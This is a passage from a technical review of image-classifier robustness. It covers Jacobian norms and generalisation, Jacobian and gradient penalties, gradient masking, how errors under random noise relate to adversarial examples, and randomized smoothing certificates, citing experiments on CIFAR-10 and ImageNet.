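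The formula also suggests that the correlation across networks partly reflects confidence. A network with uncertain predictions on more images has a higher average norm and will probably get more of them wrong. This would also explain why the Jacobian of the probabilities predicted performance better than that of the logits. Novak and colleagues prefer another interpretation, that the true classification of natural images is stable under small changes, so a stable network is more likely to be correct. They conjecture that large networks reach such solutions because more of them are available, and say that this needs further investigation.

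They studied only fully connected networks trained for image classification, and they warn against extending their findings to tasks such as weather forecasting, where a small change in the input may rightly change the answer. They did not run adversarial attacks on the networks, so the correlation concerns only typical generalisation.

### Later tests

Later work has built on the correlation more often than it has tested it. *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) introduced geometric complexity, the average squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian over a dataset, computed on logits rather than probabilities. *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2024) applies the measure to networks trained on one task and then adapted to another. It reports that low geometric complexity after the first stage is associated with neural collapse, in which a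 network's internal representations of each class cluster tightly, and with better performance when only a few examples of the new task are available. It also proves a bound on generalisation in terms of geometric complexity. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) states that geometric complexity correlates strongly with generalisation, but it cites Novak and colleagues and a 2023 paper for this claim and adds no new evidence.

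Other work looks at how sensitivity is distributed over directions, which a norm doesn't show. In a CIFAR-10 network analysed in *Neural Expansion* (2026), only 10 to 15 singular values of the Jacobian of the internal representation were clearly above zero, and more than 99.5% were effectively zero. The paper links generalisation to this insensitivity in almost every direction. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) cites a similar 2019 finding in convolutional networks, where a few large singular values accompanied good generalisation.

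The few sensitive directions also matter to an attacker. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identifies a seven-dimensional subspace for a network with 784 input values. Removing the part of each adversarial perturbation in this subspace eliminated about two thirds of the perturbation's effect, while removing the part in a random seven-dimensional subspace eliminated almost none.

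*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) is the closest recent test on modern architectures. It compared 26 pretrained encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. Each encoder had to match pictures by which shape was in which position, even though the colours all differed between them. Standard measures of how evenly an encoder spreads its outputs had almost no correlation with accuracy (r between 0.02 and 0.11). The effective rank of the Jacobian, roughly the number of directions over which the response is spread, correlated with accuracy at r = 0.69.

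This result doesn't replicate Novak and colleagues' finding. If all derivatives double, the norm doubles but effective rank stays the same. The correlation also runs in roughly the opposite direction, since encoders that respond in more directions did better. The task measures a specific ability rather than a generalisation gap. The three most accurate encoders also have the highest effective ranks, and they are the only ones in the comparison built on ResNet-50, a convolutional architecture. Without them the correlation falls to about 0.46, so part of it may come from the architecture.

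There seems to be no survey of convolutional networks or transformers as large as Novak and colleagues', so it is uncertain whether the correlation holds for those architectures. It does appear to fail when networks differ in how they were regularised, that is, in the constraints applied during training. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with several regularisers, including L² regularisation, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

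| Regulariser | Test accuracy | Jacobian norm (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| L² | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 78.6% | 5.2 |

The network with the highest norm was the most accurate, and the one with the lowest was the least accurate. The table doesn't refute Novak and colleagues' result, because these norms are for logits, and they had already found logit norms to be less predictive. But it shows that one can't choose between training methods by picking the network with the smaller derivatives.

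Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) provide a larger-scale example in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, which compares public ImageNet models of the same design. The average gradient of the loss was about a hundred times smaller in an adversarially trained Swin-B, a vision transformer, than in an ordinarily trained one, but its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 76.86% compared with 84.84%.

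### Penalising the Jacobian

The idea of penalising a network's derivatives with respect to its input dates from the early 1990s, when it served to improve generalisation. In the form that Hoffman and colleagues use, training minimises

L + (λ/2) · average of ‖J(x)‖²,

where L is the usual loss, J is here the Jacobian of the logits, the average runs over the current batch of training images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

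Computing ‖J‖² exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each class, which is prohibitively slow for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues estimate it with a random projection instead. For C classes, they draw a random vector v of length 1 in the C-dimensional space of logits. Each squared coordinate of v again averages 1/C and the cross terms cancel, so

𝔼‖vJ‖² = ‖J‖²/C.

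The vector vJ is the gradient of the single number v·z, where z is the vector of logits, so computing vJ takes only one backward pass. Multiplying the squared length of vJ by C gives an estimate that is correct on average.

The estimate is noisy for a single image. Hoffman and colleagues show that its variance is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times the square of its mean. For ten classes this factor is 1.5, so the standard deviation can be 1.2 times the true value. Averaging over a batch of 100 images with similar norms reduces the standard deviation to about 12% of the true value. In their tests, a single projection per image gave nearly the same accuracy and norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small MNIST network and about twice as long for a larger one on CIFAR-10. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had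 already used the same projection, but only to improve accuracy.

Why should a smaller Jacobian make a network harder to attack? Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, give a bound. In the linear picture, the distance from an image to the boundary between the correct class y and another class k is (z_y − z_k)/‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖. The squared length of a difference of two vectors is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths, and here that sum is at most ‖J‖². The distance d to the nearest boundary therefore satisfies

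d ≥ min over k of (z_y − z_k) / (√2 ‖J‖).

This doesn't guarantee robustness, because it assumes that the logits stay linear all the way to the boundary. It also depends on both the gap and the norm, which rescaling the logits changes without moving a boundary. On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues' penalty cut the norm from 32.9 to 1.1 with almost no change in accuracy, which they took as a sign that the boundaries had moved away from the images. The fall in the norm alone can't establish that, because shrinking the logits would also lower the norm, although the ordinary loss limits how far training can shrink them by penalising low confidence.

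Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the probabilities predicts accuracy better than the Jacobian of the logits, but *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* found it somewhat more beneficial to penalise the Jacobian of the logits. A likely reason is that training can easily shrink the derivatives of the probabilities by saturating the softmax.

### Accuracy, noise and early attacks

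The penalty had little effect on clean accuracy in the early studies. Hoffman and colleagues found no statistically significant change on MNIST, with training sets ranging from one image per class to the full 60,000. When they tested the same networks on digits from a different collection, the penalty raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.3%, while L² regularisation raised it to 83.3%. Jakubovitz and Giryes applied the penalty only in an extra phase after ordinary training, which preserved more accuracy than applying it from the start. Their networks' accuracy fell from 99.08% to 98.44% on MNIST and rose from 88.79% to 89.16% on CIFAR-10.

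Jacobian regularisation improved resistance to Gaussian noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, in a single training run at each penalty strength, Hoffman and colleagues saw a clear improvement against attacks but none against noise, even though the Frobenius norm describes the response to random noise. They suspect that the network already resisted such noise without the penalty, which the geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes plausible.

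Jakubovitz and Giryes measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that treats the boundary as flat, steps towards it and repeats until the label changes. They report the average length of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's own length:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.67% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 22.38% | 1.23% |
| Jacobian penalty | 34.24% | 3.42% |
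| Both | 36.29% | 6.03% |

The penalty nearly tripled the distance on CIFAR-10, while adversarial training hardly changed it. Such a small effect suggests that their version of adversarial training was weak, so outperforming it is weak evidence for the penalty. On MNIST, adversarial training left the average Jacobian norm at clean images unchanged, at 0.14, but reduced it at images perturbed by DeepFool from 0.188 to 0.143. A defence could in principle work this way, by changing the network around the test images rather than at them, and the average-case measure would not reflect it. The MNIST result is weak evidence of this, though, because this version of adversarial training had barely any effect.

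Hoffman and colleagues also found that the Jacobian penalty alone beat adversarial training on MNIST, under both projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest successful perturbation. Their adversarial training used a single gradient step of at most 0.01 per pixel. The projected gradient attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.125, twelve times the limit used in training. Neither study compared the penalty with a defence as strong as Mądry and colleagues' method, which trains against a multi-step attack.

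When Hoffman and colleagues combined the penalty with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the results under projected gradient descent were mixed. They suggest that this attack overestimates the distance to the nearest error and that the penalty changes the loss surface the attack explores. The Carlini–Wagner attack found no error for some images with their larger CIFAR-10 network, and they had not tuned it to fix this. Their estimate that one can typically double the distance to an error without much loss of accuracy therefore rests on attacks they knew to be imperfect.

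### Gradients that vanish

A gradient-based attack can fail because the decision boundary has moved farther from the input, or because the gradient has become too small or too erratic to follow. The second case, called gradient masking, makes a defence look successful even though misclassified inputs are as close to the original as before.

Hoffman and colleagues found a clear example when they tested defensive distillation, an earlier defence that trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature of 100. In normal use the temperature is 1, so the softmax receives logits a hundred times as large as in training and saturates. The network appeared robust to gradient attacks at temperature 1, but the attacks succeeded when the researchers computed the gradients at temperature 100. Changing the temperature only rescales the logits, so the decision boundaries were in the same place in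 both tests.

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts how stronger attacks defeated many defences that turned out to depend on gradient masking. For this reason, researchers now rely on AutoAttack. One of its four attacks, Square Attack, needs no gradients, so a vanishing gradient can't stop it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives this as its reason for trusting the results.

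Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested public models that have this problem even without a defence. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, ten steps of projected gradient descent failed on 0.25% of the ImageNet images. The loss gradient had an average size of 0.03 at these images, against about 3,000 at the images where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to zero, so there were errors near those few images too, and projected gradient descent had missed them because the sensitivity there was exceptionally low.

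AutoAttack appeared in 2020, too late for Hoffman and colleagues or Jakubovitz and Giryes to use. Their reported gains may be real, but they haven't passed this test, which later defences must pass. The best evidence that gains from a derivative penalty can hold up against AutoAttack comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who used a different penalty.

### A penalty that survives stronger attacks

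Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised the ℓ₁ norm of the loss gradient, ∇L, instead of the full Jacobian. For the usual cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, this gradient is −∇p/p. To first order, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε raises the loss by ε‖∇L‖₁, so adding a multiple of ‖∇L‖₁ to the loss approximates the inner maximum of adversarial training without running an attack. Training uses only natural images, but the penalty reduces sensitivity in the most harmful direction at each image rather than average sensitivity over random directions.

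They trained Swin transformers on ImageNet and tested them with AutoAttack at three ℓ∞ limits:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

This is a substantial gain in robustness, and gradient masking is unlikely to explain it, because AutoAttack includes an attack that does not use gradients. Robust accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the researchers raised the limit on perturbation size, as it should when an attack works properly. The penalty needed about 63% of the computation of adversarial training. It lowered clean accuracy by more than six percentage points, about as much as adversarial training did, so here too a large reduction in sensitivity did not improve typical generalisation.

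The outcome depended heavily on the activation function. With ReLU, a ResNet-50 trained with the penalty reached 16.94% accuracy on clean images and 6.82% under AutoAttack at 4/255. With GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape, these figures rose to 60.34% and 30.00%. Adversarial training gained only about one point from the same change, from 31.60% to 32.64%. To reduce a gradient penalty, training has to differentiate the gradient itself. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps from one linear region to the next, so small training steps may not reduce the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies found such penalties uncompetitive. They add that the choice of optimiser and a low initial learning rate may also have mattered.

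A penalty at the clean image still controls the network only near that image. Adversarial training's lead over the gradient penalty grew from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 4.54 at 4/255, though part of this may be because the adversarially trained network was trained on perturbations of 4/255. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* reports the same weakness for a penalty on a few sensitive directions, computed from the pattern of active units at the clean input. Once a perturbation is large enough to switch many units on or off, those directions no longer describe the network's behaviour, and multi-step adversarial training does substantially better.

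In *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018) bound the highest and lowest logit that any perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit can produce for each class, rather than relying on a derivative at one point. They multiply the widths of these ranges to get a volume, which they penalise during training. They report better resistance to attack than with earlier sensitivity penalties, without a significant loss of accuracy. However, a small volume doesn't by itself rule out a change of label, because the product can be small when one range is narrow and another is wide.

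Robustness can also improve without any direct penalty on the size of the derivatives. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer with a penalty that encouraged the gradients of its logits to concentrate on the edges in each image. The penalty constrained only the direction of these gradients, not their length. The network classified 35.02% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with zero for ordinary training, and its clean accuracy was 76.80%.

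## Do errors under random noise reveal how close adversarial examples are?

Errors under random noise show roughly how close the nearest adversarial example is, provided that the noise is strong enough to cause errors at a measurable rate. Noise the same size as an adversarial perturbation is far too weak for that. Two groups of researchers have drawn nearly opposite conclusions about what performance under noise reveals. Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples and errors under noise are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon", so one can estimate the distance to an adversarial example from the error rate. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, argue that good performance under noise hides fragility, and that random sampling is an inefficient way to find or remove it. Their measurements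 conflict much less than their conclusions, because the two groups used noise of very different strengths.

### From an error rate to a distance

In the half-space model, an error rate of 1% at noise level σ means the boundary is 2.33σ away. Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used projected gradient descent to find the nearest error they could. They tested networks with ordinary training, networks trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and one CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training.

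Most of the results lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors farther from the image than predicted. On this evidence, adversarial examples are about as close to an image as they would be for a linear classifier with the same error rate under noise, so their closeness is not surprising.

The comparison is better evidence about typical images than about individual ones. Each plotted point shows the medians of 50 images, which hides images that don't fit, and the search for errors stopped at a distance of 1. One of Ford and colleagues' illustrations includes an image that seems not to fit. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, that rate would put it at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found an error at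 0.189, in fair agreement. But an attack free to end in any class found an error at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. A flat boundary that close would turn 38% of the noisy copies into errors. Unless the network labelled a great many of the noisy copies "indri", the error set in that direction is not a half-space at the scale of the noise.

### Noisy images and the isoperimetric bound

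Ford and colleagues have another argument, which assumes nothing about the shape of the error set. It rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Of all the sets that a Gaussian sample hits with a given probability, a half-space is the one that keeps the remaining samples farthest away. If a network errs on a share μ of an image's noisy copies, with μ below one half, then

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

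where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The two sides are equal when the error set is a half-space. A fuller version of the inequality covers every distance r: the share of noisy copies with an error within r is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ). With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, half of the noisy copies must have an error within 0.23, and 99.6% must have one within 0.5. No training method can avoid this except by lowering the error rate.

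Ford and colleagues tested how close real networks come to the limit by taking 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacking every copy with 200 steps of projected gradient descent. In all five networks they examined, the median distance from a noisy copy to an error was close to the largest value the inequality allows. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased this distance, but mainly by reducing the error rate under noise.

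The inequality concerns noisy images, but an attacker usually starts from a clean one. Noise with σ = 0.1 almost always moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance close to 5.54. Suppose a network errs on every image more than 5.71 from some clean image and on none closer. It misclassifies about 1% of the noisy copies, and half of all the noisy copies are within 0.17 of an error, as the inequality requires. Yet the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times the half-space distance. Conversely, a small pocket of errors could lie right beside the clean image and contain almost none of the noisy copies. The inequality therefore proves that nonzero error under noise implies adversarial examples for noisy images, but the corresponding claim for clean images depends on the measured agreement with the half-space model.

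### How rarely random perturbations cause errors

Sutton and colleagues start from the same flat boundary and ask how often a random perturbation crosses it. Suppose that the boundary is at distance ε from an input in n dimensions, and draw perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the input. Their theorem bounds the probability of an error by

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

A short geometric argument gives this bound. The perturbations that cross the boundary fill a cap of the ball. This cap fits inside half of a second ball, which has radius √(δ² − ε²) and is centered on the boundary point nearest to the input. The half in question is the one beyond the boundary. Volume grows as the nth power of the radius, so the cap's share of the original ball is at most half of (√(δ² − ε²)/δ)ⁿ.

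The base of the power is below 1, so the probability falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions, so a random perturbation up to twice as long as the attack has a probability below 10⁻¹⁹⁰ of crossing the boundary. The upper bound rises to about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ at five times the attack's length and to about 1 in 10 million at ten times.

To test whether trained networks behave this way, Sutton and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as aeroplanes versus automobiles, and trained a small convolutional network on each. Their attack computes the gradient of the loss once, then tries 256 step lengths along it, up to a Euclidean length of 5. For every image on which the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls of two, five and ten times the attack's length. They also tested two public ImageNet networks on 20,480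 images. The CIFAR-10 figures below are medians over the nine problems that pair neighbouring classes in the dataset's list.

| | CIFAR-10 pairs | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images the attack changed | 89.96% | 94.2% | 97.07% |
| Of these, misclassified under any of 2,000 random perturbations: | | | |
| up to 2 times the attack's length | 0.17% | virtually none | virtually none |
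| up to 5 times | 2.57% | virtually none | virtually none |
| up to 10 times | 40.57% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

An image counts as misclassified here if any of its 2,000 perturbations causes an error, so the error rate per perturbation is much lower than these percentages. At ten times the attack's length, 83 of the 2,000 perturbations caused an error for one picture of a cat, and only four did for one picture of an aeroplane. Someone who tested these networks with random noise of the attack's length, or even twice that, would conclude that they were very stable.

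Both groups can be right, because an error rate is informative only when there are errors to count. With 2,000 draws, we can expect to see an error only if the error rate is at least about 1 in 2,000. In the half-space model, this requires D/σ, the distance to the boundary divided by the noise level, to be below about 3.3. The noise must then be about 17 times as long as D on CIFAR-10 and about 118 times as long on ImageNet. Ford and colleagues raised the noise until 1% of copies failed, which for a flat boundary requires noise 24 times as long as D on CIFAR-10 and 167 times as long on ImageNet. Sutton and colleagues stopped at ten times D. Drawing more samples barely helps, since even a billion draws would lower the required length on CIFAR-10 only from 17 times D to about nine times D.

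Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which random perturbations do reveal the fragility. Each class fills half of a ball of radius 1, and the two flat faces are parallel with a gap between them. If the gap has a fixed width, every point is at least half that width from the boundary, and the theorem implies that random errors are exponentially rare. If there is no gap and the classes touch, a typical point in high dimensions is only about 1/√n from the boundary, because most of a half-ball's volume is close to its flat face. A random step of length δ moves a point by about δ/√n towards or away from the boundary. Both distances shrink at the same rate as n grows, so the probability of an error stays above a fixed value. A direct calculation gives a limit of arctan(δ)/π, which is 25% for steps of length 1 and 3% for steps of length 0.1.

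Sutton and colleagues conclude that random sampling misses adversarial examples because of the margin between typical data and the boundary. This agrees with the half-space model. In the touching case, an attacker still needs a far shorter step than the random one, by a factor of order δ√n, but because there is no margin to cross, a random step of any fixed length causes enough errors to count.

### Why 40.57% is far more than a flat boundary predicts

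The theorem correctly predicts the direction of the CIFAR-10 result but is far off on its size. If the attack had found the true distance to a flat boundary, a random perturbation ten times as long as the attack's would cause an error with probability Φ(−5.54), or about 1.5 in 100 million. With 2,000 draws per image, about 0.003% of the images would have at least one error, but Sutton and colleagues observed 40.57%. At five times the attack's length, the theorem predicts no errors, but 2.57% of the images had at least one.

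Part of the reason is probably that the attack misses the nearest error. It follows one straight line, in the direction of the gradient at the original image, and Sutton and colleagues describe the length it finds as an upper bound on the distance. A length only 1.6 times the true distance would be enough to account for the figure at ten times, because a flat boundary at 0.61 times the attack's length would give an image an even chance of failing at least once in 2,000 draws.

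The overshoot would have to vary a lot between images, though. The aeroplane–automobile network, whose 40.57% is the median, had failures on 10.56% of attackable test images when the noise was five times as long as the attack, and on 0.42% when it was twice as long. If the network's boundaries were flat, the attack must have overestimated the distance to them by a factor of at least 1.6 for about two fifths of the images, 3.3 for about a tenth, and 8 for a handful.

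The attack certainly overshot in a few cases. On up to 0.26% of a network's attackable test images, some random perturbations no longer than the attack's changed the label, which could not happen if the attack had found the nearest error. The likely cause is that the step lengths are about 0.02 apart. An image only 0.001 from the boundary would have a recorded distance of 0.02, and a random step of that length could easily cross the boundary.

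We can check this more directly on individual pictures by converting the error rate into a distance to the boundary. For the cat, 83 errors in 2,000 draws with random perturbations of length 19.41 imply a flat boundary at a distance of 0.61, while the attack needed a length of 1.94. For the aeroplane, four errors with perturbations of length 3.92 imply a boundary at 0.20, while the attack needed 0.39. Sutton and colleagues chose both pictures as illustrations because random noise could fool the network, so they are not typical. The estimates are easy to test with a multi-step attack, which should find errors at about a third of the recorded attack distance for the cat and half for the aeroplane if the boundaries are flat.

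The other possible reason is curvature. If the boundary bends around the image, a long random perturbation gets closer to it than to a flat boundary, even though the perturbation is mostly sideways. A spherical boundary around the image would give the observed 40.57% if its radius were about 134 times the attack's length. Such a gentle curve would be hard to see in a plot at the scale of the attack. For perturbations five times the attack's length, the same curve has a quarter of the effect, which is too little to produce the errors observed there, so a fixed curvature doesn't explain all the figures either.

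The variation between networks fits both explanations. Across the 45 pairs, the share of images that failed under random perturbations ten times the attack's length ran from 4.73% for deer and horses to 58.79% for dogs and trucks. Among the nine neighbouring pairs, the share was 6% to 7% for the three with the shortest attacks (mean lengths of 0.37 to 0.67) and 40% to 46% for the four with mean lengths above 1.1. Over a longer attack, the gradient at the starting point can become more misleading. The random perturbations also become longer in absolute terms, so they reach parts of the boundary where a flat approximation no longer holds. A stronger attack would have separated the two effects, but Sutton and colleagues did not run one on these networks.

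On ImageNet, the gap between prediction and result is even larger. If the boundary were flat and as far away as the attack is long, noise ten times as long as the attack would cause an error with a probability of about 10⁻³²⁹, yet 2.5% of the images failed for ResNet-50. The fall from 40.57% to 2.5% is still in the direction that the higher dimension predicts. Stronger noise on VGG-19 has given results close to the half-space model. Franceschi and colleagues increased the noise until 15% of copies changed label, and found that it was then about √d times as long as the attack. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to the distance at error rates of a few per cent, but it can't predict the rare errors under weaker noise, which come from the images and directions that fit it worst.

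### Training on noise and training on attacks

If errors under random noise and adversarial examples come from the same boundary, training that reduces one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise each increased both the noise level that an average image tolerates and its distance to the nearest error. Noise training increased the tolerated noise level more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. Ford and colleagues call the gain in adversarial robustness from noise training moderate.

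Training on noise doesn't eliminate errors under noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Errors can also be spread across many images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000 under noise. If the decision boundary were flat, it would lie within 0.31 of each of these images.

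The gains can also be narrow. An ImageNet classifier trained on noisy images scored 57% on images with Gaussian noise at the highest level used in a standard benchmark. When Ford and colleagues tested it on the benchmark's published files, in which JPEG compression had slightly altered the noise, it scored 10%.

Sutton and colleagues are more negative about training with noise, concluding that it greatly reduces accuracy and does little against attacks. Their strongest noise had a length of about 32, or σ ≈ 0.58. Across the nine neighbouring CIFAR-10 pairs, training with this noise lowered median test accuracy from 95.80% to 84.55%, while the median share of attackable images rose from 89.96% to 97.73%.

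Their result looks worse than Ford and colleagues' partly because their experiment counts an image as attackable if any step up to a length of 5 succeeds. That is ten times RobustBench's ℓ₂ limit, so the distances to a network's adversarial examples could double without changing the count. The average length of a successful attack rose from the weakest training noise to the strongest in all nine pairs, although it was shorter with the weakest noise than with none. Sutton and colleagues point out that the rise may be a selection effect, because a less accurate network already misclassifies many images near its boundary, and the average excludes those images.

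The other difference is how much the noise varied in strength. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so Sutton and colleagues' networks trained on noise of almost constant strength and never on a nearly clean image. Ford and colleagues drew a new noise level for each image, between zero and a maximum. On ImageNet, with a maximum of σ = 0.4, this lowered clean accuracy only from 75.9% to 74.2%. Sutton and colleagues' networks may therefore have lost much of their accuracy because of their training schedule.

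Testing with noise can also expose defences that don't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that stronger attacks had already broken, including JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, and a network that removes perturbations before classification. These methods had seemed robust because of gradient masking, but none of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A noise test uses no gradients, so masking can't affect it, and it takes much less work than a careful attack.

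But a defence can fail the noise test and still resist small adversarial perturbations. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small ℓ∞ perturbations, yet under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 it scored 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under pepper noise, which corrupts isolated pixels, it scored 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. The network seems to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as black or white. If the threshold is 0.5, no change of less than 0.5 to a black pixel has any effect, however the attacker chooses it. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes a black pixel past the threshold about 5% of the time, which makes more than 30 stray white dots in a mostly black picture of 784 pixels. The network's response to a perturbation is flat at first and then jumps, so the half-space model doesn't apply.

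Severe loss of contrast is a different kind of exception. On CIFAR-10 pictures with the benchmark's strongest contrast reduction, adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%, and training on noise with a maximum of σ = 0.1 cut it to 19.4%. Both methods also did much worse than ordinary training on severe fog. A plausible reason is that low contrast shrinks the pixel differences that classification depends on, and these networks have learned to ignore small differences. Ford and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. The link between adversarial robustness and robustness to corruption therefore holds for noise and for the kinds of blur on which adversarial training helped, but not for every corruption.

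### Randomized smoothing

So far, the step from noise to distance has depended on the shape of a network's boundary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, remove this dependence by building a new classifier out of the old one. Take any base classifier f and a noise level σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses most often when Gaussian noise of that level is added to the input. If f chooses the top class with probability p_A and no other class with a probability above p_B, then g returns the top class for every perturbation of Euclidean length less than

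R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is again the half-space distance. For example, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 gives R = 0.23. Ford and colleagues used this number to estimate the distance to the nearest error, but here it is a guaranteed radius, whatever the shape of f's boundary.

The proof uses the base classifier f that would be worst for g, given only that f chooses the top class on a share p_A of the noise around x. When an attacker moves the centre of the noise by δ, this share falls most if f's boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ, by an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics. The share is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Since f could have such a boundary, nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

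A later result, which Cohen and colleagues mention, shows more directly why an average over noise can control the worst case. Let p(x) be the probability that f chooses the top class when noise is added to x. Smoothing prevents Φ⁻¹(p(x)) from changing by more than 1/σ per unit of distance anywhere in input space. This function equals zero where p is one half, so any point where it equals 2.33 is at least 2.33σ from the nearest point where p is one half. A small derivative at one point would not guarantee this distance, because the slope could be larger elsewhere.

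In practice, p_A has to be estimated. Suppose that σ = 0.25 and that f labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a picture "cat". We can then be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least about 0.989, which gives a certified radius of 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 0.25 × 2.29 ≈ 0.57. If an attacker moves the picture by 0.4, the smoothed classifier still returns "cat", because f would give that label to at least Φ(2.29 − 0.4/0.25), or about 75%, of noisy copies of the moved picture.

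The guarantee holds for g but not for f. Noise with σ = 0.25 moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 13.9, and almost never less than 1. So f could misclassify every point within a distance of 1 of the clean image, including the image itself, without changing the counts above. If f is a linear classifier with two classes, f and g coincide and the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary. For any other network, a high score under noise certifies only the vote over noisy copies, so the guarantee applies only when that vote is used to make predictions.

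The vote is only as good as the base classifier's accuracy under noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images. Noise training has a different purpose here from the one Sutton and colleagues tested, since f itself may remain easy to attack. The choice of σ involves a compromise. Stronger noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the picture, as Cohen and colleagues' results for ImageNet show:

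| ℓ₂ radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

### Samples and dimensions

Sutton and colleagues object that defences of this kind need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, because random perturbations rarely find an error. This is a fair objection to using noise to search for a base classifier's adversarial examples, but it doesn't apply to Cohen and colleagues' certificate, which doesn't depend on finding an error. If the base classifier gives every noisy copy the same label, the number of copies alone gives a lower limit on p_A, and neither this limit nor the radius formula contains the dimension.

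However, the number of samples needed grows very quickly with the radius. Even if f returns the same class everywhere, 100,000 samples certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million samples, and 6σ about 7 billion. With 100,000 samples, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 samples, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture and gave 65% accuracy, although the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can force the classifier to abstain, without making it wrong, by moving a picture to a point where the vote is nearly even.

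Dimension matters through the Euclidean norm, which scales with the number of pixels. Cohen and colleagues argue that higher-resolution images tolerate stronger noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and averaging them reduces the noise. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of sixteen reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ and the certified radius can both be four times as large. But changing every pixel by a given amount also produces a perturbation with four times the Euclidean length, so the guarantee is no stronger per pixel.

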